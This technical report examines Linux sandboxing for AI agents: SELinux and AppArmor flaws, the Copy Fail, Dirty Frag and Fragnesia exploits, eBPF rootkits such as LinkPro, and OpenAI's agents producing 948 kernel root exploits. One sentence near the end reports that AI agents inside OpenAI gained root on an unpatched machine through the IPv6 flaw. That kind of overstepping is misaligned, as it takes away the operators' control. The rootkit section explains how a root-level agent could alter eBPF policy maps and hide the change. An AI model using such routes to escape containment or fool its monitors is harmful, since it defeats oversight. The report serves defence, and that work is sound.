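Software around a module can fail as well. The program that starts containers, runc, uses a library to work with SELinux. In a security update for its container platform, Red Hat fixed a flaw in that library that could let an attacker escape from a container. An operator relying on SELinux to confine containers would have been exposed even though SELinux's kernel code wasn't at fault.

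After CrackArmor, Ubuntu fixed another AppArmor flaw, a memory leak in three of its kernel versions that a local attacker could use to exhaust the machine's resources. These cases fit Findlay and colleagues' observation that every major Linux confinement system has had vulnerabilities. There are too few flaws here to rank the modules, especially since researchers don't study all the modules equally closely.

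Landlock is designed to accept rules from ordinary processes, so its developers can't assume that only an administrator will reach the code that reads them. They have to treat every set of rules as possibly hostile. Landlock is also very small, and Salaün's tests cover most of it. These are reasons to expect fewer errors like those in AppArmor's profile code, though they don't establish how many Landlock has.

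### Writing to a file without asking

The exploit in Red Hat's test uses one of a family of flaws that researchers disclosed in quick succession in spring 2026. The flaws involve the page cache, where the kernel keeps the contents of recently used files in memory to avoid reading them from disk again. Processes that use the same file normally share one cached copy, even in different containers.

Some kernel functions transform data, such as by decrypting it. Writing the result over the original saves time and memory, and is safe if nothing else needs the original. But if the original is a page of the page cache, the kernel changes a copy that every other process relies on. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats, describes the common mistake as working in place on shared cached pages without checking for exclusive ownership. It lists two well-known predecessors, Dirty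 COW in 2016 and Dirty Pipe in 2022.

A flaw like this defeats the usual file checks because the attacker's process requests only read access, which the permission bits and the security module both allow. The kernel itself then changes the file. If the file is a program that runs with root's rights, the attacker can gain those rights, even though every rule about who may write to the program is still in force.

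Theori, a security company, disclosed the Copy Fail flaw (CVE-2026-31431) on 29 April. The flaw was in the interface that lets ordinary programs use the kernel's encryption functions. The CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) says that a user could change four bytes at a time in the cached copy of any file they could read. The kernel didn't mark the cached copy as modified, so it never saved the change to disk, and file-integrity checks could miss it. The attack didn't depend on timing, which made it unusually reliable.

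Taeyang Lee of Theori found the flaw with the help of Xint Code, the company's AI tool for finding vulnerabilities. According to Bugcrowd, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, Theori says the tool needed about an hour and a single prompt. The flaw had been in the kernel since 2017. Linuxfabrik's *Kernel Vulnerability 'Copy Fail' (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those under active attack on 1 May, two days after disclosure. Red Hat had released all its fixes by 13 May.

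InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag on 7 May. One of its two flaws (CVE-2026-43284) was in the kernel's code for IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and the other (CVE-2026-43500) was in the code for RxRPC, a protocol that a distributed filesystem uses.

Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300), also in the code for IPsec, followed on 13 May. William Bowling of the security company Zellic found it, again with an AI tool. The kernel marks network data that shares memory with something else, such as the page cache. Tenable's *Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300)* explains that this mark could disappear when the kernel merged two buffers, so the kernel then treated the shared memory as safe to overwrite. According to Help Net Security's *Fragnesia*, Kim said that the patch for one of the Dirty Frag flaws had "accidentally activated" Fragnesia. Ubuntu's *Fragnesia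 Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) rates its severity at 7.8 and says that one kernel update fixes both Dirty Frag and Fragnesia.

### Red Hat's test of Fragnesia

Sean Rickerd, a technical marketing manager at Red Hat, tested Fragnesia on OpenShift, the company's platform for running containers across many machines. The test system's kernel contained the flaw. Rickerd loosened the settings in steps to see which protection would stop the exploit.

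The exploit had to reach network code that is open only to processes with certain capabilities, which an ordinary process can get by creating a user namespace. The exploit failed in a container with OpenShift's default settings because SELinux, together with OpenShift's limits on the privileges a container may request, prevented it from creating the namespace.

Rickerd next let the container run as root, which many companies do for old applications that expect root access. OpenShift has a setting called "anyuid" for this purpose. The exploit failed again because the processes still had SELinux's container label, and the policy for that label didn't allow the namespace operations.

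For the last configuration, Rickerd gave the container OpenShift's "privileged" setting, ran it as root, and turned off its seccomp filter. The exploit could now create a user namespace. It then had to link a user inside the namespace to one outside by writing to a special file, but SELinux blocked the write. As a result, according to Rickerd, the exploit never obtained the capabilities it needed and never reached the vulnerable network code.

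This is a good result for SELinux because it blocked the exploit without any rule about Fragnesia, after the operator had given up the protections that would normally have stopped it first. The policy generally restricts the creation of a root-like user inside a container, so it would also hinder other exploits that start this way. OpenShell's seccomp filter, which stops an agent from creating user namespaces, would probably have blocked Fragnesia too.

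But Rickerd markets the product he tested, and he tried only one exploit on one system. He doesn't report a run with SELinux switched off, which would have shown whether the exploit worked on that kernel. He also calls the last configuration about as permissive as an OpenShift container can realistically be, but an administrator can exempt a container from SELinux's confinement.

Red Hat's official advice is more cautious than the blog post. A Red Hat support page confirms that Dirty Frag and Fragnesia affect OpenShift 4. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* lists SELinux among measures that help reduce the risk, alongside disabling remote login and not running containers as root. It recommends updating the kernel regardless, which is sensible because SELinux leaves the bug open to any process that its policy allows to reach it.

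### The same module under other policies

SELinux had not stopped Copy Fail a couple of weeks earlier. Red Hat (2026) describes a test on OpenShift in which Rickerd used it to become root inside the container within seconds. Copy Fail doesn't require a user namespace. It needs only a socket (a channel that programs normally use to communicate) of a particular type that connects to the kernel's encryption functions. Neither SELinux nor OpenShift's other defaults stopped the container from creating one.

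Rickerd then tried several ways of getting from the container to the host, and all of them failed. Root inside the container was still subject to SELinux and had few capabilities. But he warned that a container deployed by an administrator might behave differently. Im (2026) reported in *Copy Fail* that the flaw's discoverers did get out, going from a Kubernetes container to root on the host. (OpenShift is built on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers.) Because containers share the page cache, a change made in one can affect a file that a more privileged process outside it uses. If that process then does the damage, the rules on the attacker's own process don't help much.

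*Copy Fail on Debian and SE Linux*, a blog post from May 2026, reports running the same exploit on the same vulnerable kernel under two SELinux policies, a comparison that Rickerd's Fragnesia test lacked. Under Debian's default policy, people who log in are "unconfined", meaning that SELinux allows them nearly everything, and the exploit gave an ordinary user root. When the tester assigned the user to a confined role, SELinux blocked the exploit from creating the socket it needed, and the exploit failed. Some programs could still offer a confined user a way into an unconfined role, so the post recommends removing the parts of the policy that allow this as well as updating the kernel.

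Android's policy is much stricter. Android's developers list what each part of the system may do and design the rest of the system to fit the list. GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, says the policy lets only one system process, which prepares bug reports, use the type of socket that Copy Fail needs. In a later post, the project says current Android policies also block Dirty Frag.

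SELinux was present in all these cases, so knowing that a system "has SELinux" is of little help in predicting whether it would stop a given exploit. One also needs to know what the policy allows. Android's approach is easier on a phone, where one project controls most of the system, than on a developer's machine, where an agent may need to run compilers, package managers and programs it has just written. But few of these programs need direct access to the kernel's encryption functions, so an operator could deny that access to most agents without preventing useful work.

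After Copy Fail became public, the CERT Coordination Center recommended blocking the relevant type of socket with a seccomp filter, an AppArmor rule or an eBPF program. A seccomp filter can do this because a system call specifies the socket's type as a number.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31431 Mitigation for Managed OpenShift (Zero-Reboot BPF LSM DaemonSet)* offered some customers a BPF LSM program that they could load on running machines while they waited for a fixed kernel. This is a strong practical argument for BPF LSM, because an operator with hundreds of machines can block a newly discovered attack route without restarting any of them. But the program could help only once somebody knew which operation to block, and Copy Fail had been exploitable since 2017. A policy that already denied unnecessary sockets would have protected the machine for all that time.

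### The kernel flaw that bypassed SELinux

In July 2026, Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* disclosed a kernel flaw that SELinux could not contain (CVE-2026-53362). The code that splits large network packets into smaller ones lacked a limit, so the kernel could write past the end of the intended memory. An attacker could build on this error to read and write any kernel memory, then change the attacking process's recorded identity, bypass SELinux and escape from a container to the host.

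The flaw affected Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10. Red Hat released the first fix on 2 July, the day after it published the bulletin, and reported on 14 July that it had fixed all affected products. OpenShift wasn't affected because it runs on version 9.

SELinux can stop an exploit only while the attacker still depends on the kernel's normal services. If SELinux blocks a process from creating a namespace or a socket, the attacker can't reach the faulty code behind it. This works even if nobody knows the code is faulty, so a policy can block an exploit written years later.

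Rickerd's Copy Fail test showed that SELinux can still restrict an attacker who has become root. It loses that control once the attacker can write to kernel memory, which holds both the policy and the label SELinux uses to identify each process.

The published attacks on Fragnesia and the IPv6 flaw both required namespaces that an ordinary user can create only through a user namespace. On Rickerd's OpenShift system, the SELinux policy blocked that step. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 allows it by default, so an attacker could go on to corrupt kernel memory. A policy that denied user namespaces to the attacker's process would also have prevented the published IPv6 attack, even though SELinux could not counter the result of that attack.

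GrapheneOS says that most privilege-escalation flaws in Linux corrupt memory, like the IPv6 flaw, and that logic errors like Copy Fail are rare. A security module can prevent exploits of either kind by refusing an early step. But a memory error is more likely to give the attacker direct control of the kernel, so the module can do less if it doesn't refuse in time.

Operators who couldn't update immediately could instead turn off user namespaces for everyone. Red Hat warns that this breaks containers that run without root privileges and some application sandboxes, which rely on user namespaces for isolation. An LSM policy can let the program that sets up a sandbox create a user namespace but deny it to the agent inside.

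## Rootkits that use eBPF

An intruder who has become root on a Linux machine usually wants to stay there unnoticed. A rootkit is software that hides the intruder's files, processes and network connections from the machine's owner. Elastic Security Labs' *Hooked on Linux* traces how rootkits moved from hijacked software libraries to kernel modules, and more recently to eBPF.

eBPF suits intruders for much the same reason that it suits defenders. A tool that lists running processes gets its information from the kernel. A defender's eBPF program can watch the kernel's reply, and some kinds of eBPF program can also change the reply before the tool reads it. An intruder with root can therefore remove a process from the list while it keeps running. A kernel module could do the same and more, but many systems accept only signed modules, and a faulty one can crash the machine and alert its owner.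 The verifier spares the intruder most such crashes. It also accepts programs that falsify a list, since these don't endanger the kernel itself.

### How LinkPro's operators got root

Synacktiv's *LinkPro* (October 2025) describes a previously unknown eBPF rootkit that the security company found while investigating a break-in at a customer of Amazon's cloud service. In the conference talk *Rootkit eBPF LinkPro impliqué dans une compromission AWS*, Synacktiv analyst Letailleur (2026) adds that the company handled the incident in summer 2025. The intruders had diverted payment requests, stolen data and demanded a ransom.

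The intruders got in through an internet-facing Jenkins server, which builds and deploys software, by way of a known flaw. From there they started their own containers on several Kubernetes clusters. These containers were privileged and could read and write the host's entire filesystem, which gave the intruders nearly all of root's powers on the host. They used these powers to collect passwords and access keys for other services. About three weeks later they moved on to the servers that ran the business and installed LinkPro there.

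The intruders got in through the Jenkins flaw and reached the hosts because the clusters let them start privileged containers. Nothing in this account involves a flaw in eBPF.

### What LinkPro hid, and what exposed it

LinkPro removed its own files from directory listings. Linux presents each running process as a directory, so the same method also hid LinkPro's processes. It also interfered with the list of loaded eBPF programs, where an administrator who suspected an eBPF rootkit would look.

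Synacktiv found two versions of the rootkit. One contacted its operators' server. The other waited for a specially marked network packet and then accepted commands from the packet's sender for an hour. Two more eBPF programs disguised those commands as traffic to a port the firewall already allowed, which made the firewall's logs harder to match with activity on the machine.

To hide its eBPF programs, LinkPro needed an optional kernel feature meant for testing how software handles errors. Recent kernels for Amazon Linux and Ubuntu 24.04 include it, but Debian's stable version doesn't. Where the feature is missing, the verifier rejects the program that does the hiding. LinkPro then used an older method, a shared library that the system loads into most programs and that hides some of the same traces. Blocking eBPF completely would have made LinkPro easier to find but wouldn't have kept it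 off the machine.

Letailleur demonstrates several ways to detect such a rootkit on a running system. When a process loads an eBPF program that can change other programs' memory, the kernel logs a warning that identifies the process. Investigators can also find hidden processes by comparing the ordinary process list with the output of a tool that counts each process's system calls. A hidden process still has to make system calls, so it will appear in the tool's output but not in the list.

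LinkPro's developers hid its eBPF programs but forgot to hide the maps those programs used and the links that attached them to the kernel, so an investigator could still list both. The hiding module also hid too much. In tests for the monitoring company Datadog, described in *Detection primitives for eBPF rootkits*, Susini and Muir (2026) set the module to hide a single harmless program, but the list of eBPF programs stopped at that entry, so all the later ones disappeared too. Looking up a missing program directly by its number still worked, which made the gap easy to confirm.

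A more careful developer could fix these mistakes, so Susini and Muir recommend recording every eBPF program as it loads, before it can run and interfere with the tools watching it. They also studied VoidLink and the rootkit from a malware campaign called Atomic Arch, which kills debugging tools that try to examine its processes. Each rootkit relied on a helper function that ordinary monitoring programs rarely need, such as one that changes another program's memory, replaces a kernel function's result, or kills a process. One such helper in a new program is suspicious, and two or more within an hour are strong evidence of a rootkit. This approach is sensible, though Datadog sells a product that uses it. It works only if the defender is already recording programs when the rootkit arrives.

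### TripleCross and VoidLink

TripleCross is an academic demonstration that h3xduck built in 2022 for a bachelor's thesis. In *Offensive eBPF*, h3xduck (2025) recalls struggling to get it past the verifier. *TripleCross* lists its capabilities, which include hiding files, taking over running programs and accepting commands from another machine.

The list also includes a "local privilege escalation" module, which lets the intruder run other programs as root. Someone with root must first attach the eBPF programs, so an ordinary user can't become root with the module alone.

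TripleCross also has a weakness that most eBPF rootkits probably share. The kernel drops all eBPF programs when the machine restarts, so something else has to load them again with root privileges. TripleCross leaves configuration files on the disk for this purpose and uses eBPF to hide them. LinkPro disguised itself as a standard system service. Both rootkits can hide their files only while they are running, so an investigator who examines the disk from a clean system can see them.

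VoidLink is a much larger toolkit for controlling machines in the cloud. Check Point Research found the first samples in December 2025, apparently while VoidLink was still in development, and described them in *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026). It had 37 plugins for tasks such as stealing passwords, escaping from containers and erasing logs. The rootkit it uses depends on the machine's Linux version: eBPF on 5.5 or later, a kernel module on somewhat older versions, and a shared library on the oldest. The division may be less strict in practice, since Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink*, an analysis of leaked source code, describes a combination of kernel modules and eBPF.

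VoidLink's tools for gaining privileges are separate from its rootkits. One plugin was meant to exploit Dirty Pipe, the 2022 kernel flaw, but Check Point found that it wouldn't have worked.

Check Point had seen no evidence of real VoidLink infections when it published its first report in January 2026. Susini and Muir later counted VoidLink among rootkits found "in the wild", but they analysed its code rather than an attack on a particular victim. LinkPro is therefore much better evidence of how criminals use eBPF in practice. A week after the first report, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concluded that AI had written almost all of the toolkit, probably under one person's direction. If so, one person using AI can now build a sophisticated rootkit.

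The original BPFDoor used classic BPF rather than eBPF, and only to pick out the network packet that activated it, although Synacktiv cites it as an example of eBPF's usefulness to attackers. A classic filter can select packets, but it can't change the information the kernel returns to other programs. This seems to be why *Detection and Mitigation of eBPF Security Risks in the Linux Kernel* (Costanzo, 2025) discusses BPFDoor separately from eBPF rootkits. Letailleur lists a newer BPFDoor variant among malware that does use eBPF, so a sample called BPFDoor could use either.

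### What root can do to an eBPF policy

LinkPro, TripleCross and VoidLink use eBPF to keep and hide control that an intruder already has, so they aren't evidence that eBPF gives an ordinary user root. But if an AI agent became root in some other way, such as through a kernel flaw or a badly configured container, it could interfere in similar ways with any eBPF policy meant to contain it.

An attacker with root can leave the policy program attached and change its data, which is harder to notice than detaching the program. Suppose a BPF LSM program looks up each file in a map of permitted files before letting the agent open it. If the attacker adds the developer's private keys to the map, the program will allow the agent to read them. An administrator who checked only that the right program was still attached would find nothing wrong.

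According to Costanzo, maps have no built-in isolation between programs, so anyone with enough privileges can change or delete entries that another program depends on. He thinks this especially affects tools such as Tetragon and Datadog's, which use maps to coordinate many small programs. Deleting or corrupting a few entries could paralyse the whole tool.

Rules about sequences of events are especially exposed. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains that maps keep their contents between runs of a program, and that programs attached at different points can share them. A rule such as "no network access after reading a secret" needs a map to record that an agent has read the secret. If an attacker erases that record, the rule will no longer stop the agent from using the network. ActPlane's rules depend on similar records.

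An agent might not need root to change an eBPF filter if the defender carelessly leaves it access to the filter's maps. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (2023) proposes a version of seccomp that uses eBPF, and warns that anyone with access to a filter's maps could change how the filter behaves. In its design, the program that installs the filter first closes its own access to the maps. A program that launches an agent should do the same, because the agent could otherwise inherit that access, much as it can inherit open files under Landlock.

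The documented rootkits mostly falsified what programs outside the kernel could see. A BPF LSM program decides inside the kernel, so a false list of processes wouldn't mislead it. But administrators rely on those lists and on alerts from monitoring software. An intruder who had weakened a policy could use a rootkit to hide the change, which is one reason to keep some monitoring outside the machine. Costanzo also notes that eBPF monitors can miss events even when nobody interferes with them, so an empty log doesn't prove nothing happened.

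### Signed eBPF programs

One defence is to load only programs that someone trustworthy has signed. Linux has supported this since version 6.18, according to *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected* (Alden, 2025). Standard tools adapt an eBPF program to each kernel as they load it, so a signature on the developer's original wouldn't match the final program. KP Singh solved this by signing a small loader program that is identical on every machine. The kernel checks the loader's signature, and the loader then adapts and installs the real programs.

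In the original version, the loader also checked that nobody had altered those programs. Paul Moore, who maintains the LSM framework, and James Bottomley objected that a security module had to approve the load before this check ran, and so might record a success for a load that later failed. Singh and Alexei Starovoitov, an eBPF maintainer, replied that once the kernel had verified the loader, the loader's check could be trusted like any other. In October 2025 Starovoitov rejected an alternative from Blaise Boscaccy, a developer at Microsoft.

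The critics later got much of what they wanted. In a May message, *security*, Boscaccy (2026) proposed a separate security module called Hornet that would do the checking inside the kernel. eBPF developers then accepted a different change, which makes the kernel verify the loader and its data together. *Verify BPF signed loader at load time* (Linux security module mailing list, 2026) describes the old arrangement as sound but acknowledges that the split had been a "recurring objection". The change went into the eBPF development tree on 8 July, so it probably reached users in Linux 7.3.

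For someone containing an agent, the default matters more than this dispute. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing* explains that unsigned programs still load exactly as before. The kernel records whether a program had a valid signature, but a security module has to refuse programs without one. IPE, an existing module, could enforce such a rule in future, but for now operators have to write it themselves as a BPF LSM program. The rule should also specify which keys to accept, because the kernel can check a signature against keys that a user has supplied. A signed program still has to pass the verifier, because a valid signature shows only where the program came from and that nobody has changed it.

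A strict signing rule would have kept LinkPro's eBPF programs out of the kernel, unless the intruders had stolen a trusted key or removed the rule. It wouldn't have blocked the shared library that LinkPro used as a fallback.

Linux also has two protections for maps, and the signing scheme uses both for the loader's data. An operator can "freeze" a map, so that software outside the kernel can no longer write to it, or make it "exclusive", so that only one specified eBPF program can use it. Freezing would suit a fixed list of permitted files but not one that an administrator needs to update. Exclusive maps are a poor fit for tools whose programs share data. Neither protection stops someone with root from detaching the program that enforces the policy.

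### Restricting root itself

Garrett (2026) explains in *Linux Lockdown and Hibernation (again)* that root could traditionally alter the running kernel despite the hardware barrier around it, for example by loading a module or getting a device to overwrite memory. Kernel lockdown closes routes like these. It has been part of Linux since version 5.4, released in 2019, and several distributions turn it on automatically when a machine starts with Secure Boot, which accepts only signed boot software.

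Lockdown would probably have hampered the rootkits described here. It blocks unsigned kernel modules, and in recent kernels it also blocks eBPF programs that change other programs' memory, which both LinkPro and VoidLink used to hide. But it is designed to protect the kernel from root, not to protect one eBPF program from the administrator, so someone with root can still load many other eBPF programs, change maps and detach policies on a locked-down machine.

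Cisco and OpenAI recently announced Shirudo, a security platform built on eBPF that tries to close that gap (Bisi 2026, *Shirudo*). Its main purpose is to deliver temporary fixes for kernel flaws quickly. Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki report in *shirudo* that one operator needed 26 to 30 hours to protect all its machines against Copy Fail, one such flaw, with a BPF LSM program. They consider even 24 hours too long.

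Shirudo is also designed to withstand a hostile root user. It starts early in the boot process and loads a BPF LSM program that checks every later request to use eBPF, including those from root. The same program stops other software from touching Shirudo's files and attached programs. Each operation needs a valid signature, and the machine's security chip helps keep a history of operations. If this works as designed, an agent with root couldn't simply detach the policy that contains it. However, Shirudo runs in the kernel it protects, so it can't be relied on against an agent that exploits a kernel flaw to write to kernel memory.

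Most operators can take simpler precautions today. Letailleur recommends that Kubernetes operators forbid privileged containers, keep containers from mounting the host's filesystem, and block access to the socket that controls Docker. He also recommends logging every eBPF program that loads, especially on machines where nobody should be using eBPF. The container restrictions would have blocked the method that LinkPro's attackers used to gain root, and an agent's container rarely needs the access that these restrictions remove.

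## OpenAI's search for privilege-escalation flaws in the Linux kernel

LinkPro's operators became root because the clusters let them start privileged containers. An agent in a carefully configured container would probably need a kernel flaw instead, so the protection a container gives depends partly on how hard such flaws are to find. They have become much easier to find. In October 2026, OpenAI used a group of AI agents to search the Linux kernel, and in about 30 hours they built working exploits for 948 separate flaws, all of which gained root. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, puts the cost at $1.2 million.

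### From scouting to patching

*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) reports that OpenAI divided the work among several kinds of agent. Scout agents went through millions of lines of code and picked out the parts most worth auditing. Analyst agents read those parts and flagged anything that looked wrong. A triage stage then tried to trigger each suspected bug in isolated virtual machines, and reproduced 1,724 of the bugs.

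Exploit agents then tried to use these bugs to become root. They had to get past standard hardening, such as the random placement of the kernel in memory and a processor feature that stops the kernel from running code in an ordinary program's memory. They succeeded with 948 bugs, or 55% of those reproduced. At least ten of their techniques were previously unknown, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). Finally, the pipeline drafted a patch for each flaw for people to review.

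Fikar reports in *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* that the run also found 219 information leaks with working demonstrations. As with the leaks Heimdall found in eBPF programs, an attacker would need a second bug to become root.

Because the agents reproduced the bugs, these numbers are much more reliable than a list of suspected bugs would be. According to *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from ISRG, the nonprofit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, most of the content of an AI-written bug report in 2025 was likely to be worthless. In 2026 there is usually a real bug, although models still often misjudge how serious it is. A working exploit mostly settles how serious a bug is. The severity of the 776 bugs that the agents reproduced but didn't exploit is less clear. Some may only crash the machine, while others may be exploitable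 by a better model or with more time.

Fikar calls the model GPT-5.6 Cyber. Slashdot and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) identify it as GPT-6 Cyber. This is more likely, because OpenAI hadn't released the model at the time of the run and announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November.

### What an exploit costs

The search cost $1,213,430, according to Amprazis (2026) in *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες*. That is $1,280 per exploit, including the money spent on bugs that led nowhere. Kovacs (2026) gives the same per-exploit figure in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. The agents finished an exploit about every two minutes on average.

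Amprazis reports that bug bounty programmes, which pay researchers for reporting flaws, would have paid between $18.9 million and $66.3 million for the whole set, or roughly $20,000 to $70,000 per flaw. The API bill was between 2% and 6% of that total.

The bill covers only the use of the model. It leaves out human labour and the cost of training the model and building the pipeline. Axios says that OpenAI's researchers reviewed the findings before reporting anything to the kernel's maintainers. Such a review can take a lot of effort. In similar work on other open-source projects, described in OpenAI's June announcement *Patch the Planet* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits committed its entire research organisation to the initial phase, and its engineers checked every issue by hand because the models produced many false positives. Somebody also has to review and test each kernel patch,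 and operators have to install the fixed kernel on every machine.

An attacker trying to break out of a sandbox needs only one working exploit and doesn't have to write a clear report, propose a patch or convince a maintainer. The attacker still needs a capable model. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework, up from "High" for the previous version, and Bot Mutiny reports that only a small group of approved customers could use it at first.

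### How many an agent could reach from a sandbox

All 948 flaws are local, meaning that the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine, as an AI agent usually can. But an agent behind a tight seccomp filter can reach far less of the kernel than an ordinary user logged in to a desktop computer.

Neither OpenAI's summary of the run nor the short reports by Fikar and Slashdot specify which kernel version and configuration the agents attacked, exactly what rights they started with, or whether they could create user namespaces. The kernel was probably recent, because Fikar says the October run found far more than an earlier one even though developers had been patching in between.

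These conditions could change the count a great deal. Fragnesia, for example, needs a user namespace, so it would count only on a system that lets ordinary users create one. A flaw in a driver matters only if the machine loads that driver. If the agents tested a kernel with almost every optional feature turned on, many of the 948 flaws won't exist on a typical server.

About a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). If that third refers to the 948, about 630 were new. A flaw can be discussed publicly before anyone has fixed it, or even realised that it could give an attacker root. For instance, a developer might report an odd crash that nobody investigates, and that report would make an attacker's search easier.

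The totals published from the run don't include a count of the flaws that an agent could reach from a tightly filtered sandbox. The share is probably small, because a filter like OpenShell's blocks access to much of the kernel's code, but a small share of the 948 flaws could still be enough for an agent to escape. If a sandbox blocked 95% of them, 47 would remain, and the average cost of a usable exploit would rise to about $26,000. If it blocked 99%, nine would remain, and the average cost would be about $128,000, which a well-funded criminal group could still afford.

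OpenAI could largely answer this question by running its exploits inside a few common agent sandboxes and publishing how many still work. That number would be a minimum, because an attacker might be able to adapt some of the exploits that failed.

*ExploitGym*, a benchmark whose targets include the Linux kernel, tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit, with protections switched on or off. The best models of spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced working exploits for 157 and 120 vulnerabilities respectively, and models still had some success with widely used defences turned on. GPT-6 Cyber has since reached 48.5% on the benchmark, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny. These results suggest that general hardening won't stop strong models for long, but they provide little evidence about filters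 that prevent a program from reaching the faulty code at all.

### GhostLock, fifteen years in the kernel

One flaw from earlier in the year shows why filters can't always do that. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) describes GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499), which Nebula Security found with its AI tool VEGA. The flaw had been in Linux since version 2.6.39, released in 2011. It lets an ordinary user become root in about five seconds, and the exploit works 97% of the time. Researchers report that it can also let an attacker escape from a container to the host.

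The error is in the kernel's code for futexes, which programs use to make one thread wait while another finishes with shared data. The kernel sometimes keeps a pointer to memory it has already released, and an attacker can use this to run code with the kernel's privileges.

Operators could block Copy Fail with a seccomp filter with little disruption, but a filter that blocked futexes entirely would break most of an agent's tools, because nearly every multithreaded program uses them, including the language runtimes agents rely on. A narrower filter might work, since the faulty function is part of the code for a special kind of lock that few programs use, and seccomp can filter by futex operation. But an operator would have had to choose that rule before July 2026, when nobody had a particular reason to distrust this code.

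GhostLock is also evidence that old, heavily used code can be unsafe even after many people have looked at it. The same code has had at least one other recent flaw. InfoQ (2026) lists futexes among the areas in which Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who reported one of the verifier errors, had confirmed kernel flaws by April.

### Will the supply run out?

Results like these support the view that kernel exploits are now so easy to develop that no sandbox sharing a kernel with its host can be trusted. They also support the opposite view, that defenders will use the same tools to find and fix the flaws until few are left.

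The trend so far fits the first prediction better. In June, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber had produced 24 privilege-escalation exploits for Linux, out of hundreds of possible issues. GPT-5.6 Sol then produced 166, and GPT-6 Cyber produced 948. The last two used the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, so most of the improvement probably came from the model, unless OpenAI also gave the later run a much larger budget. The 166 exploits were only a small part of what could be found, and many more may remain beyond the 948.

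Comparing two runs could give a rough estimate of how many remain, much as ecologists estimate a lake's fish population by tagging some fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch. Suppose 100 flaws from the earlier run were still unfixed in October. If the October run found 90 of them again, it was probably finding about 90% of the exploitable flaws, which would put the total near 1,050. If it found only 30, the total would be nearer 3,200. Either estimate would probably be too low, because two similar models tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. The overlap between OpenAI's runs would still be more informative than another large total.

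There are also good reasons to expect the supply of flaws to shrink eventually. GhostLock survived for fifteen years, but developers had to fix it only once. Defenders can search new code before most users get it. In Chrome's JavaScript engine, OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws, and developers fixed three of them within days of introducing them. If kernel developers searched every change this way, they could stop many new flaws from reaching a release. Repeating the October run every month would cost about $15 million a year, which isn't much to share among the companies that depend on Linux.

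Anthropic says in its account of Mythos Preview that attackers may have the advantage in the short term, but that defenders should have it in the long term, after a tumultuous transition. ISRG leaves open which side will gain overall. Anthropic's forecast seems more likely than not to hold for the kernel, but it depends on defenders getting each new model well before attackers do, because a stronger model can find flaws that every earlier search missed.

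OpenAI ran the search before it released GPT-6 Cyber, which gave defenders a short head start. According to Amprazis, developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws (about 6%) by 6 November. Approved customers had begun to receive the model on 5 November.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

OpenAI says that maintainers are moving quickly, and 61 fixes within weeks of the run is respectable. Maintainers also have many other reports to handle, since the kernel's security list now gets five to ten a day, up from two or three a week, according to daily.dev's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability*. At that rate, OpenAI's single run found as many flaws as the list would receive in three to six months.

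Some flaws don't reach the maintainers for a while. In April, InfoQ reported that several hundred kernel crashes found with AI still needed a person to validate them. Researchers who check each crash before reporting it leave known flaws open for longer, but if they skip the checks, maintainers have to sort the real problems from the false alarms.

An AI-written patch for every flaw should help, as long as the patches are good. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* found that ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had a low success rate when asked to fix six serious and complicated vulnerabilities, including Copy Fail. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without breaking anything else. The models often closed only some of the routes to the flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without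 removing the underlying cause.

This result probably understates what OpenAI's pipeline can do. The researchers chose difficult cases and sometimes deliberately gave the models incorrect or incomplete information to imitate real working conditions, and GPT-6 Cyber is a newer and more specialised model. But a patch can stop the exploit that an agent has just written and still leave another way to reach the same bug, so maintainers are right to review each patch rather than merge them all quickly.

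A correct patch protects a machine only once the operator installs it, which normally means restarting. Until then, the patch shows attackers where the flaw is. AI makes this worse because an attacker may need only a hint. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, before a public fix was available. Open-source projects usually keep a serious flaw secret while they prepare a fix, which works poorly if a rumour is enough to reveal it. Publishing hundreds of kernel fixes also gives attackers hundreds of precise hints about machines that haven't installed them. For an operator who updates slowly, the effort to find and fix these flaws could therefore raise the risk for a time.

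SecurityWeek reports that on 19 July, AI agents inside OpenAI used the IPv6 flaw Red Hat had disclosed on 1 July to gain root access on a machine that hadn't yet been patched.

### What this means for an agent's sandbox

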